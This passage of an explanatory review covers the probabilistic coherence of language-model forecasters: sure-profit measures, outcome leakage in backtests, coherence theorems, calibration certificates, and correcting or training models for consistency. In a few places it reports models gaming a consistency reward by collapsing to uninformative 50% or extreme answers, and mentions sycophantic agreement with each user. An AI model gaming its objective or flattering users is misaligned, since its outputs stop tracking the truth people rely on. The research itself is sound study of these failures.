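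The ranking doesn't simply follow general ability, though, since GPT-OSS-120B was more coherent than newer, more capable models. The rank correlation is so high that GPT-OSS-120B must also have been among the seven most accurate.

### Outcomes the models may have seen

The stock returns date from August to December 2025, and Andrews and Sarkar warn that the training data of several models extends beyond that period, so these models may have been trained on the outcomes. Because of such *leakage*, a forecasting test can measure memory instead. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) gives the example of a model that is given a 2021 statement by the US central bank and "predicts" higher inflation because its training data showed that inflation rose.

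Leakage could also create a false link between coherence and accuracy. A model that had memorized every outcome would answer 0% or 100% each time, which gives a perfect Brier score and leaves a bettor no sure profit.

The stock test limits the risk that a model has already learned the returns it is asked to forecast, because GPT-OSS-120B came out before the first of them and the prompts don't name the stock. But the prompts show the real dates, so a model that has learned that the whole market fell on a certain day could use that.

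No model can have remembered much, or its Brier score would have been far lower. But even a little memory can lower the score considerably. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) consider a model whose leaked knowledge moves each forecast a fraction w of the way from what it would have been without the leak to the actual outcome. This leaves 1 − w times the original error, and because the Brier score squares the error, moving halfway cuts the score by three quarters.

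In the stock test, if w were only 0.05, a forecast that would have been 50% without leakage would become 52.5% for events that happened and 47.5% for events that didn't. A model's average Brier score would fall from about 0.205 to 0.185, a drop as large as the gap between the most and least accurate of the 15 models. The same shift would reduce the sure profit by only about 5%, because it would shrink every discrepancy in proportion. Leakage therefore can't explain why the models differ so much in coherence, but it could easily have changed their accuracy ranking.

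Zhang and Stadie show that leakage can't be detected just by checking whether a model scores better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it. They scored five leading models on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by as much as 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd. Models know more about the period just after their training ends than about later periods. The paper proves that scores alone can't separate this legitimate advantage from leakage. An auditor needs other evidence, such as a comparison with a related model whose training data ends earlier, or a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff.

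Stated cutoffs are also unreliable. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka and colleagues describe a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on November 15, 2023. This may have been a guess, since the press had already discussed a visit. Paleka and colleagues advise leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, and note that only the release date sets a strict limit on what a model can have seen. The same version of GPT-4o was among the 2024 forecasters, and many of the questions they answered were settled between May and its release in August. Leakage is unlikely for those questions, because they were settled more than six months after the stated cutoff, but we can't rule it out.

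Search tools can also leak later information to a forecaster. When the researchers limited a web search for "wuhan" to pages from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. Yuan and colleagues' news forecaster also relied on searches restricted by date.

Even the choice of questions can give answers away. Suppose a tester in 2025 picks a question from 2021 on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if the answer was "no". Questions written from news articles are similarly biased towards events that happened. Paleka and colleagues list the news questions from the 2024 consistency study as at risk of this bias, although that study's altered variants partly correct for it. The recorded outcomes for those questions are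 also wrong in 1% to 5% of cases.

Such flaws would matter less if they helped every model equally, but some models may exploit them more than others.

Accuracy rankings also depend on the mix of questions. The *Pitfalls* paper describes a hypothetical test in which half the events have a 50% chance of happening and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets an average Brier score of 0.125. Another forecaster knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others. That forecaster averages about 0.10 and looks better. A different mix of questions could therefore change how well coherence appears to predict accuracy for the same models.

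### Larger gaps and larger errors within one model

Potash avoided these problems by writing items whose correct probabilities he could calculate, so there were no outcomes to leak. He compared each model's direct answer with the sum over cases computed from its other answers, then measured how far the direct answer was from the correct probability. Within each of the seven models, larger gaps between the direct answer and the sum went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the gap was above 0.5 in log-odds, the average error was between 2.2 and 4.8 times as large as when the gap was below 0.1.

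Part of this relation is arithmetic. If a model's direct answer is 45% and its sum is 31%, the two errors must add up to at least 14 points, wherever the truth lies. A large gap therefore means that at least one of the two has a large error. If the two errors were independent and about equally large, this alone would produce a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 between the gap and the error in the direct answer.

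That can't be the whole explanation, because the errors are far from independent. GPT-6.1 Sol's average gap was 0.08 while its average error was 0.34, so its direct answer and its sum were usually wrong in the same direction by nearly the same amount. Independent errors as small as its gaps would barely affect its accuracy, yet it had the highest correlation, 0.62.

Item difficulty probably accounts for much of the rest. Across the seven models, the average error of the direct answer was 0.09 on items that stated every number and 0.69 on items that used words such as "usually". The gaps were also larger on the verbal items. Items that are hard to judge tend to produce both errors and gaps, even if neither causes the other. Some of the measured error on the verbal items also arises because the models read "usually" as a different number from the one Potash had in mind.

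The correlation is still useful, since someone who doesn't know the truth can treat a large gap as a warning. A small gap is weaker evidence of accuracy, because even when the gap was below 0.1, the models' average errors were between 0.21 and 0.41, or roughly five to ten percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

A large gap also doesn't show which answer to distrust. When the gap was above 0.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sum was closer to the truth than its direct answer 64% of the time, but Claude Haiku 5.5's was closer only 28% of the time.

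Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, found a similar split between two text classifiers, Jev and Laya. Joy tested them on customer requests with 150 possible purposes in ten broad groups. Each system chose a purpose directly, and also gave the probability of each group and of each purpose given its group, which Joy multiplied together. A coherent system would give the same result both ways. Both systems were incoherent, but using the multiplied probabilities instead of the direct choices lowered Jev's accuracy by 22.9 percentage points and raised Laya's by 21.3 points.

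### Are stronger models just better at both?

Paleka and colleagues accept that their correlation may arise partly because better models are both more consistent and better at forecasting. A model with more knowledge and more careful reasoning would make fewer mistakes of every kind. The sure profit would then predict accuracy because both reflect general ability, and making a particular model more coherent might not improve its forecasts.

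One way to test this is to compare models of similar general ability. Removing the part of both profit and Brier score that exam results predict approximates this comparison, but it requires knowing how closely exam results correlate with profit. If that correlation were 0.6, the correlation between profit and Brier score on the market questions would drop from 0.62 to about 0.43. With 14 forecasters, a correlation that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. A convincing test would need many more models, ideally including some that are strong in general but incoherent.

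A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only how coherent its forecasts are. Yuan and colleagues made their forecaster's answers fully consistent by adjusting them as little as possible, which improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Averaging ten separate forecasts for each question removed only about half of the inconsistency but improved the Brier score by 6.6%. If coherence itself made forecasts more accurate, we would expect the first method to give the larger gain.

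Researchers can also test the reverse, by training a model to be accurate and seeing whether it becomes more coherent. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 52,000 forecasting questions written from news articles. They rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not consistency. The model became more accurate and better calibrated on later events, and more consistent on Paleka and colleagues' long-term questions. Differences in model size or starting knowledge can't explain these gains, because the comparison is between the same model before and after training. The result suggests that learning to forecast well also makes a model somewhat more coherent, which would produce a correlation between the two even if coherence did nothing for accuracy.

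## What can be proved about accuracy from incoherence alone?

A correlation across 14 or 15 models may not hold for the next model, but two theorems apply to every forecaster. For any incoherent set of forecasts, there is a coherent set that is more accurate however events turn out. And if a forecaster's answers to many related questions are incoherent on average, they can't all be well calibrated. Coherence doesn't guarantee accuracy or calibration, since a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and know nothing about the events.

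### A better forecast in every possible world

De Finetti showed that for any incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a lower total squared error in every possible world. For example, if exactly one of two parties must win, the model that gave both parties 60% has a total squared error of 0.52 whichever party wins, while a forecast of 50% for each has an error of 0.50.

| Forecast | Squared error if the Democrats win | Squared error if the Republicans win |
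|---|---|---|
| 60% and 60% | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The proof uses the same geometry as the argument that incoherent answers always allow a Dutch book. Let q be the stated answers, c the nearest coherent point, and w any possible world, each plotted with one dimension per question. The total squared error of a forecast is its squared distance from the world that comes about. Expanding the square gives

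|q − w|² = |q − c|² + |c − w|² + 2(q − c)·(c − w).

Every possible world lies either on the boundary through c perpendicular to the gap or on the side of it away from q. The last term therefore can't be negative, so the error of q exceeds the error of c by at least |q − c|², the squared length of the gap. In the election example, this squared length is the 0.02 in the table.

The gain can be larger in some worlds. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, consider a forecaster who gives 95% to one event and 55% to a second event that the first implies. For example, the first event could be that a train is over an hour late, and the second that it is late at all. The nearest coherent forecast is 75% for both.

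| What happens | Error of 95% and 55% | Error of 75% and 75% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over an hour late | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| Late by less than an hour | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.48 |
| On time | 1.205 | 1.125 | 0.08 |

The squared length of the gap between q and c is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, which is the smallest gain in the table. No other forecast can guarantee a larger gain, because if we weight the worlds by the probabilities that produce c, the average gain of a forecast g over q is |q − c|² − |g − c|², which is at most |q − c|².

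Dragonevskiy extends the proof to partial corrections, which enforce only some of the coherence conditions. Moving the answers to the nearest point that satisfies those conditions also lowers the squared error in every world, as long as the points that satisfy them form a convex set containing all the possible worlds.

### How much the theorem promises

The guaranteed improvement in the average Brier score is at most d², the square of the capped-stake profit, because d is also the largest correction that any answer needs. The election model reaches this limit, since its profit is 0.10 and its Brier score falls by 0.01, from 0.26 to 0.25. The theorem makes almost no difference for a model as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B. On a stock-day with its average profit of 0.0021, the guaranteed improvement is at most about 0.000004, while the most and least accurate models in that test differed by 0.019.

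The theorem shows only that some coherent forecasts beat an incoherent one whatever happens, and these can be few. To beat 60% and 60% whoever wins, a coherent forecast must give the Democrats between about 49% and 51%, and the Republicans the rest. If the model instead kept its 60% for the Democrats and lowered the Republicans to 40%, its answers would be coherent. But their total error would be 0.32 if the Democrats won and 0.72 if they lost, compared with 0.52 either way for 60% and 60%. Answers of 99% and 1% are also coherent, and their error is 1.96 if the Democrats lose.

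Predd and colleagues also prove that no forecast beats a coherent one in every world. Any other forecast has a higher expected error under the distribution that produces the coherent forecast, so it must do worse in at least one world. This is as true of a forecast of 99% and 1% as of any sensible forecast. If the Democrats win, the 99% and 1% forecast has an error of 0.0002, and few other forecasts have an error that low.

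The theorem also assumes that someone knows which worlds are possible. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a claim about a remote digit of π, the only coherent alternative is the correct answer, 0% or 100%, which the forecaster may be unable to compute.

### One answer may get worse

Only the total error over all the answers is guaranteed to fall. If the Democrats win, lowering both parties' probabilities from 60% to 50% raises the squared error on the Democrats from 0.16 to 0.25 but reduces the error on the Republicans from 0.36 to 0.25, so the total falls from 0.52 to 0.50.

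Kato proves that, without knowing outcomes, no rule for changing a single answer can guarantee that its expected squared error won't rise, unless the event is certain or impossible. The original answer may already be the true probability, and then any change raises the expected error by the square of the change. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each, and their true chances are 60% and 40%. Moving both answers to 50% raises the expected error on the Democrats' question from 0.24 to 0.25 and lowers it on the Republicans' from 0.28 to 0.25.

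### The market-maker profit as a gain in score

Predd and colleagues prove the theorem for every continuous *proper* score. Under a proper score, forecasters expect their best result only when they report the probability they believe. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who believes 60% expects an error of 0.24 if they say 60% and 0.2425 if they say 65%. Absolute error is not proper, because the same person expects an error of 0.48 if they say 60% and 0.47 if they say 65%.

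The theorem fails for absolute error. A forecast of 60% for each party has a total absolute error of 1.00 whichever party wins. A coherent forecast has a total above 1.00 if the party it favors loses, and a total of exactly 1.00 if it gives each party 50%.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −log p when an event to which the forecaster gave probability p happens, and −log(1 − p) when it doesn't. A trader who moves a price in the logarithmic market earns exactly the improvement in score from the old price to the new one. The market-maker profit is therefore the largest improvement in total logarithmic score that anyone can guarantee without knowing the outcomes.

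The two answers of 60% have a total logarithmic penalty of 1.427 whoever wins, compared with 1.386 for two answers of 50%. The difference, 0.041, is the market-maker's profit in the election example. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, state the theorem for any proper score. The nearest coherent forecast scores better than the stated one in every world, by at least the distance between them, as measured by the distance that corresponds to the score. For the logarithmic score, that distance is the relative entropy.

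The size of the guaranteed gain depends on the score. The pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01) both have a guaranteed gain of 0.005 in squared error, although their market-maker profits differ more than fivefold.

The scoring rule affects which coherent forecast to prefer. Suppose a model gives 99% to one wording of a question and 50% to another. The best replacement under the logarithmic score is 90.9% for both wordings, which improves the total score by 0.51 whether or not the event happens. But if the event doesn't happen, this replacement has a total squared error of 1.65, compared with 1.23 for the original answers. The best replacement under squared error is the average, 74.5%, and in this case it beats the original answers under both scores.

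### Calibration without outcomes

Incoherence in a model's average answers also limits how well calibrated its individual answers can be. Suppose a model forecasts many two-party elections and is well calibrated on both parties. Its average probability for each party then equals the share of elections that party wins. The two shares add up to 100%, so the two average probabilities must as well. Kato proves that, for any set of related questions, if the answers to each question are calibrated, the average answers are coherent.

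Incoherence can prove miscalibration without any outcome data. If a model gives each party in a set of two-party races a 60% chance of winning on average, its forecasts for at least one party are miscalibrated. The parties' true shares of wins sum to 100%, but the model's averages sum to 120%, so the mean error across the two parties is at least ten points.

Calibrated answers can still be incoherent in individual elections. In one of Kato's examples, adapted here to elections, a model gives the Democrats a 100% chance when they are going to win and 0% when they are going to lose, and each happens half the time. It always gives the Republicans 50%. The answers about the Democrats are always right, and the Republicans win half the time, so both sets of answers are perfectly calibrated. But the two answers add up to either 150% or 50%, so a bettor with a capped stake makes a sure profit of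 0.25 in every election.

Kato's main example shows how much a tester can prove in a mixed case. A model gives four pairs of answers equally often.

| Democrats | Republicans | Total | Capped-stake profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 50% | 150% | 0.25 |
| 0% | 75% | 75% | 0.125 |
| 100% | 25% | 125% | 0.125 |

The average answer is 50% for each party, so the averages are coherent. The tester doesn't know who won and has to find the smallest miscalibration that any set of results would allow.

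The model's error is smallest if the Democrats win exactly when it gives them 100%. Its answers about the Democrats then have no error, and neither do its answers of 50% about the Republicans. Its answers of 75% and 25% are each off by 25 points, because the Republicans always win when it gives them 75% and never when it gives them 25%. These make up a quarter of all its answers, so the average error is 1/16, or 6.25 points.

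A bettor can prove a minimum profit that holds whatever the results. The bettor's stake on each party may depend only on the model's answer about that party.

- On the Democrats, the bettor buys a half-unit bet at 0% and sells one at 100%. Neither bet can lose money.
- On the Republicans, the bettor buys a half-unit bet at 75%, sells one at 25%, and does nothing at 50%.

In the third row of the table, the bettor pays 0.375 for the two bets and collects 0.50 whoever wins. In the fourth, the bettor takes in 0.625 and pays out 0.50. The sure gain is 0.125 in half of the elections, so it averages 1/16 over all of them. If every answer were calibrated, these bets would break even on average. The bettor's average gain can't exceed the average miscalibration, so the miscalibration is at least 1/16.

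A stricter standard judges the two answers together, across all the elections in which the model gave that same pair. When it says 100% and 50%, the true frequencies still add up to 100%, so the two errors total at least 50 points. Averaged over all four pairs, the miscalibration by this standard is at least 3/16, which is also the average capped-stake profit in the table. Ordinary calibration tests judge each answer separately, so someone who reported the average sure profit as ordinary miscalibration would claim three times as much as can be proved.

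Tiny differences in the answers can greatly change the ordinary lower bound on miscalibration. Suppose the model that always answered 50% about the Republicans instead answered 49.9% when it gave the Democrats 0%, and 50.1% when it gave them 100%. The bettor could then infer the Democrat answer from the Republican one, and the bound would jump from zero to about 0.25. Rounding to whole percentages would return it to zero. Kato therefore only allows stakes that change gradually with the answer, much as logical induction only allows traders whose orders change continuously with the price. The resulting bound is smaller, but it is above zero in exactly the same cases as the ordinary one.

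### Seven certificates

Kato calls such a lower bound a *certificate* and computed certificates for four systems that return probabilities: Jev, a commercial decision model; Eikos-4B, a small open model; Qwen3.5-4B, the model Eikos-4B was built from; and DeBERTa, an older text classifier. The systems sorted news articles into four topics and encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. For each text, they answered a multiple-choice question about its category. For each category, they also answered one yes-or-no question about whether the text belonged to it and another about whether it didn't. This made 12 answers per news article and, with five added questions about groups of categories, 47 per encyclopedia entry.

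A simulated bettor learned its stakes from earlier texts and fixed them before seeing the answers on the next one. Kato counted the bettor's profit in the world that was worst for it, so the calculation never used the correct category. He ran a pilot on 200 texts, registered the method, and then collected the main data, up to 10,000 texts per system. Jev's pilot answers on the encyclopedia set were too close to coherent to justify a full run, which left seven combinations. The last column in the table is an ordinary estimate of miscalibration that does use the correct categories.

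| System | Texts | Certificate | Estimate with correct categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | News | 0.029 | 0.059 |
| DeBERTa | News | 0.070 | 0.121 |
| Eikos-4B | News | 0.095 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | News | 0.185 | 0.217 |
| DeBERTa | Encyclopedia | 0.032 | 0.050 |
| Eikos-4B | Encyclopedia | 0.054 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Encyclopedia | 0.194 | 0.215 |

All seven certificates are positive. Qwen3.5-4B's certificate of 0.194 means that its answers on the encyclopedia set were off by at least 19.4 percentage points on average, with each type of question counting equally. If the texts are independent draws from one source, the chance that any of the seven overstates the miscalibration is at most 5%. The certificates were between about half and nine tenths of the estimated miscalibration, and on each set of texts they ranked the systems in the same order as the estimates. A lower bound can't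 guarantee the right order, though, because one system's miscalibration may be easier to detect than another's.

A simpler bettor, who learned one fixed stake per question and ignored the answers, did at least as well in six of the seven cases. Most of the miscalibration the certificates detected was therefore probably a bias in the averages, such as a tendency to say "yes" too readily to both a question and its opposite.

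The certificates depend on the tester getting the logical relations right. When Kato left out one of three possible categories in a simulation, a perfectly calibrated and coherent system received a lower bound of 0.20. So far the certificates cover the sorting of existing texts, and nobody has computed them for forecasts of future events.

A certificate of zero proves nothing about accuracy. Kato gives the example of a system that forecasts a fair coin toss. Half the time it answers 30% to a question and 70% to its opposite, and the other half it answers 70% and 30%, regardless of how the coin lands. Every answer is 20 points off the true probability of 50%, but each pair adds up to 100%, so the bettor can't make a sure profit.

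Making a system coherent can worsen its calibration under the measure the certificates use. Suppose one of three parties must win, and a model always gives them 60%, 60% and 10%, while they actually win 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The nearest coherent answers are 50%, 50% and 0%. Switching to them lowers the total squared error by 0.03 whichever party wins, as the theorem guarantees, but raises the average gap between the answers and the true frequencies from 16.7 to 20 percentage points.

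### Coherent forecasters who know nothing

The simplest coherent forecaster picks one possible world at random, then answers 100% to everything true in that world and 0% to everything false. These answers come from a distribution that puts all its weight on one world, so a bettor can't make a sure profit from them on any set of questions. If the forecaster chose the world by tossing a coin for each basic question, its expected Brier score on those questions would be 0.50, twice as bad as always answering 50%.

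The forecaster who answers 50% to everything is not fully coherent, but does well on the ten consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues. A third forecaster treats every basic event as an independent coin toss, so it gives 50% to each event, 25% to both of two events, 75% to at least one of two, and 12.5% to all of three.

| Check | 50% to everything | Independent coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 50% + 50% = 100% | 50% + 50% = 100% |
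| Paraphrase | 50% = 50% | 50% = 50% |
| Consequence | 50% ≤ 50% | 50% ≤ 50% |
| And | 50% is between 0% and 50% | 25% is between 0% and 50% |
| Or | 50% is between 50% and 100% | 75% is between 50% and 100% |
| And-or | 50% + 50% = 50% + 50% | 50% + 50% = 75% + 25% |
| But | Fails: 50% is not 50% + 50% | 75% = 50% + 25% |
| Conditional | Fails: 50% × 50% is not 50% | 50% × 50% = 25% |
| Double conditional | Fails: 50% × 50% × 50% is not 50% | 50% × 50% × 50% = 12.5% |
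| Expected evidence | 50% = 25% + 25% | 50% = 25% + 25% |

The market-maker profits on the first forecaster's three failures are 0.17, 0.07 and 0.19, for an average of 0.04 across the ten checks. Constant answers of 50% would therefore have looked more coherent than the answers of o1-mini, which made real forecasts and averaged 0.06. If developers reward a model only for consistency in training, it can drift towards such uninformative answers.

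The coin-tossing forecaster passes all ten checks using only the meanings of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Its Brier score on the basic questions is exactly 0.25, just good enough to be included in the 2024 study's comparison of coherence with accuracy. It would have had the best possible coherence and the worst accuracy of any forecaster in that comparison. The positive correlation in the study therefore depended on which forecasters the researchers tested.

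A larger set of questions can expose this forecaster. On the 14 stock questions, it does as badly as constant answers of 50%. But once it learns that exactly one of the four ranges must occur, it can give each range 25% and add these up to answer the other ten questions. All 14 answers are then coherent, even though the forecaster has used none of the past returns in the prompt. If returns followed a bell curve, its average Brier score would be about 0.214. The 15 language models scored between 0.197 and 0.216, so this forecaster would have come first for coherence and close to last for accuracy.

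## What happens when a model is corrected or trained to offer no sure profit?

Researchers have tried replacing a model's answers with coherent ones after the fact, and training the model to give coherent answers. Both methods usually reduced the sure profit, but neither reliably made the forecasts more accurate. The reason for trying them is that for any incoherent set of answers, some coherent set is more accurate however events turn out.

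### Correcting a forecast with related questions

When an arbitrageur trades against the market maker, the prices end up at coherent values. Paleka and colleagues treat these final prices as improved forecasts and built a program around them, called ArbitrageForecaster. To answer a question, the program

1. has a language model write related questions, such as the question's negation,
2. gets the forecasting model's probability for each question in a separate query,
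3. works out where an arbitrageur would move the prices, and returns the new price of the original question.

For example, suppose a model gives a train a 60% chance of being late and a 50% chance of not being late. The second answer implies a 50% chance of lateness. The arbitrageur averages the log-odds of 60% and 50%, so the program returns 55%.

Corrections based on the expected-evidence check use a second event. Suppose the model, when asked directly, gives the train a 50% chance of being late. It also gives a 50% chance of rain, and a 60% chance that the train is late if it rains and 20% if it doesn't, which together imply a 40% chance of a late train. The arbitrageur again averages the log-odds of the two figures, 50% and 40%, and the program returns 45%.

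A corrected forecaster may still fail the check that the program used to correct it, because the program writes a new set of related questions each time. Paleka and colleagues give an example with three wordings of one question, where the program pairs each wording with the next. If the model answers 50%, 60% and 70%, the program returns about 55% for the first wording and 65% for the second, and a bettor can still profit from the difference.

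The program can repeat the correction on its own output. In a second round, it combines the 55% and the 65% and returns about 60% for the first wording. With each round, the answers to neighbouring wordings draw on more of the same underlying forecasts. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the repeated corrections settle on a value strictly between 0% and 100% for every question, the sure profit on that check shrinks to zero. Repeated correction should work especially well for the negation check, because negating a question twice gives back nearly the original question.

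The proof covers only negation and paraphrase, the checks where the original question fully determines the related ones. The other checks need a new second event each time. Repeating the conditional checks would also produce questions about "A given (B given C)", which has no meaning in probability theory.

Repeating the correction is also expensive. Correcting one forecast on all ten checks takes 49 calls to a language model. In a second round, each of those calls can require a corrected forecast, which takes 49 calls of its own, so *r* rounds can take up to 49ʳ calls. Four rounds would need almost six million calls and cost about $2,500 per question, even with GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024. Correcting on negation alone is much cheaper because four rounds need only 16 forecasts.

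### Four corrected versions of GPT-4o-mini

Because of the cost, Paleka and colleagues tried only a few versions, all based on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the average market-maker profit on their news questions before correction and after four rounds. The column headings name the checks the program used for correction. For expected evidence, it used a different second event in each round.

| Check | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
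|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| Double conditional | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
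| Average of all ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Correcting on negation worked as intended on negations, cutting the profit from 0.036 to 0.004 and the failure rate from 43% to 9%. But the profit on the conditional check more than doubled, from 0.062 to 0.131, and the average over all ten checks rose to 0.046, slightly worse than the average for a forecaster who answers 50% to everything. The forecasts also became less accurate, with the Brier score rising from 0.185 to 0.201.

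The loss of accuracy is consistent with the theorem that coherent answers can always do better, because the Brier score here counts only the original questions, not their negations. If the model answers negated questions less accurately, averaging in those answers makes the original forecasts worse.

The same explanation could account for the damage to other checks. Suppose a model gives two events chances of 50% and 40%, and a 15% chance to both happening. When the program prompts it for the chance that they will *not* both happen, the model ignores the "not" and answers 15% again. This implies an 85% chance of both, so the program averages the log-odds of 15% and 85% and returns 50%. The corrected chance of both events is higher than the 40% chance of one of them. GPT-3.5-turbo made this kind of mistake in the 2023 tests, but Paleka and colleagues did not check whether GPT-4o-mini did.

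Correcting forecasts on paraphrases lowered the Brier score to 0.175, and almost all of the drop came in the first round. This correction amounts to averaging several forecasts of the same event, which also helped Yuan and colleagues' news forecaster.

The expected-evidence correction gave the best results. It lowered the profit on all ten checks, including those it did not use, and improved the Brier score to 0.173. Most of the improvement came from the first round, which cut the average profit from 0.030 to 0.021 and the Brier score to 0.172. The program gives more weight to an answer that already reflects earlier related questions, so later rounds can do little to improve it. In log-odds, the first round moves the answer halfway towards the figure implied by the new questions, the second a fifth of the way, the third an eighth and the fourth an eleventh.

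Paleka and colleagues are hopeful that correcting a forecaster on more checks at once would work, since the version corrected on both negation and paraphrase improved on both. But they saw no reliable gains in accuracy or on the checks that a correction did not use, and they conclude that natural ways of making a forecaster more consistent tend to overfit to particular checks. They had thought the expected-evidence correction would help broadly, but they find the evidence for this unclear. They suggest comparing it with a prompt that has the model think about the same related questions before answering, which might improve the forecasts as much without any arbitrage.

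Dragonevskiy tested a simpler correction on 412 factual claims. He moved a small Qwen model's answers to the nearest coherent ones, without writing any new questions. Reconciling claims with their negations raised the model's accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, but reconciling two wordings of the same claim lowered it by about three points. A correction can lower squared error and still leave fewer right answers. For example, if a model gives a false claim a probability of 45% in one wording and 80% in another, one of its two answers is right. Moving both to 62.5% lowers the total squared error from 0.84 to 0.78 but makes both answers wrong.

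### Putting the profit into the training objective

Correction leaves the model unchanged, and ArbitrageForecaster needs extra queries for every forecast. Training could avoid both problems, but developers usually train a language model by scoring each answer separately. In the position paper *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this approach misses many failures because they appear only when someone compares answers. For example, a model may agree with whatever each user believes, and each answer can look reasonable until we compare it with the answers given to users who believe the opposite.

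They propose scoring groups of related answers together, alongside the usual training objective, and describe three ways to do it:

- Treat consistency as a strict requirement, and look for the best model among those that meet it.
- Add a penalty for inconsistency, with a weight that sets how much of the original objective to give up for it.
- Find the consistent answers closest to the model's own, and train the model towards them.

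Paleka and colleagues suggest something close to the third option. A developer could use ArbitrageForecaster to correct a model's forecasts, train the model on the corrected forecasts, and repeat. They compare this to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned from the results of its own searches.

Andrews proposes using the capped-stake profit as the penalty. The developer divides the possible outcomes into non-overlapping cases, such as rain in Boston but not in New York, and asks the model about events made up of those cases, so the logical relations are known in advance. The arbitrageur's best bets also show which answers to change. In the stock example, where the arbitrageur staked a third of a unit on each of three ranges, raising either narrow answer or lowering the wide one by 0.003 would cut the profit by 0.001.

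Andrews recommends keeping the model in a single role within each batch of questions, because we might not expect a weather forecaster and a novelist to give the same probabilities. He would describe each problem in several ways and penalise the model when its answers depend on the wording. A second model could invent problems that the first is likely to do badly on.

He also suggests penalizing inconsistent choices, which a model with coherent probabilities can still make. For example, a shopper might buy basket A on a day when basket B costs less, and basket B on a day when A costs less. If the shopper always prefers more to less, no fixed set of preferences explains both purchases. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat gives the exact condition under which such preferences can explain a list of purchases, so a developer can measure how far a model's choices are from meeting it.

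Andrews and Sarkar see the profit as a promising reward for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from scores on its output. The linear program computes the profit exactly, which may make it less noisy than a score from a trained reward model. GPT-OSS-120B was already almost perfectly coherent when it saw all 14 stock questions together, and Andrews and Sarkar hope that training could teach models to think through related events even when a user asks about only one.

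Gregor Betz and Kyle Richardson made an early attempt at training for coherence in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023). They trained language models on artificial text and made the models' probabilities more coherent through self-training, in which a model learns from its own output. They did not use a bettor to search for conflicts.

All the researchers who propose penalties also warn about their limits. A model can score well on consistency while giving unhelpful answers, for example by being so cautious that it never contradicts itself. Pres and colleagues therefore want developers to combine consistency with other training goals. Andrews notes that a model's answers could be coherent even if the distribution behind them is terrible. Paleka and colleagues expect a model could learn to exploit a consistency score, and suggest having an adversary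 choose the checks.

### Training a small model against a bettor

Dragonevskiy, working alone, tested such a penalty in five experiments and set the criteria for success before each one. The first was his measurement of four small open models. He had planned to drop the project if every model's median profit was below 0.05 on checks within a single question format, and it was. He continued because negations and pairs of formats allowed larger profits, and he aimed the training experiments at those.

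In the second experiment, he trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer yes-or-no factual questions. Half the runs also included a penalty equal to the largest sure profit a bettor with capped stakes could make from just two answers, either to a claim and its negation or to the same claim in two formats.

The table shows the results of this experiment and the next, which added a calibration term. It gives the median profit on new pairs of claims and negations, the mean profit from betting on one format against another, and the share of correct answers to new factual questions and to questions that require a chain of comparisons (for example, A is taller than B, and B is taller than C).

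| Training | Runs | Profit, negations | Profit, two formats | Facts correct | Chains correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.237 | 0.097 | 55% | 73% |
| Facts only | 4 | 0.331 | 0.094 | 86% | 95% |
| Facts and penalty | 4 | 0.003 | 0.043 | 79% | 70% |
| Facts only, next experiment | 10 | 0.282 | 0.116 | 83% | 94% |
| Facts, penalty and calibration term | 10 | 0.0015 | 0.041 | 85% | 91% |

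The penalty cut the profit on negations about a hundredfold. But in two of the four runs, the model's answers stopped tracking the truth, and it did no better than chance on the chain questions. Dragonevskiy found that the model collapsed into either answering 50% to everything or giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the facts. Both patterns are coherent, and nothing in the training discouraged them on the claims that the bettor traded. The other two runs avoided the collapse, and in one of them the profit on negations fell to 0.006 while the model still answered 97.5% of the chain questions correctly.

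### Adding a calibration term

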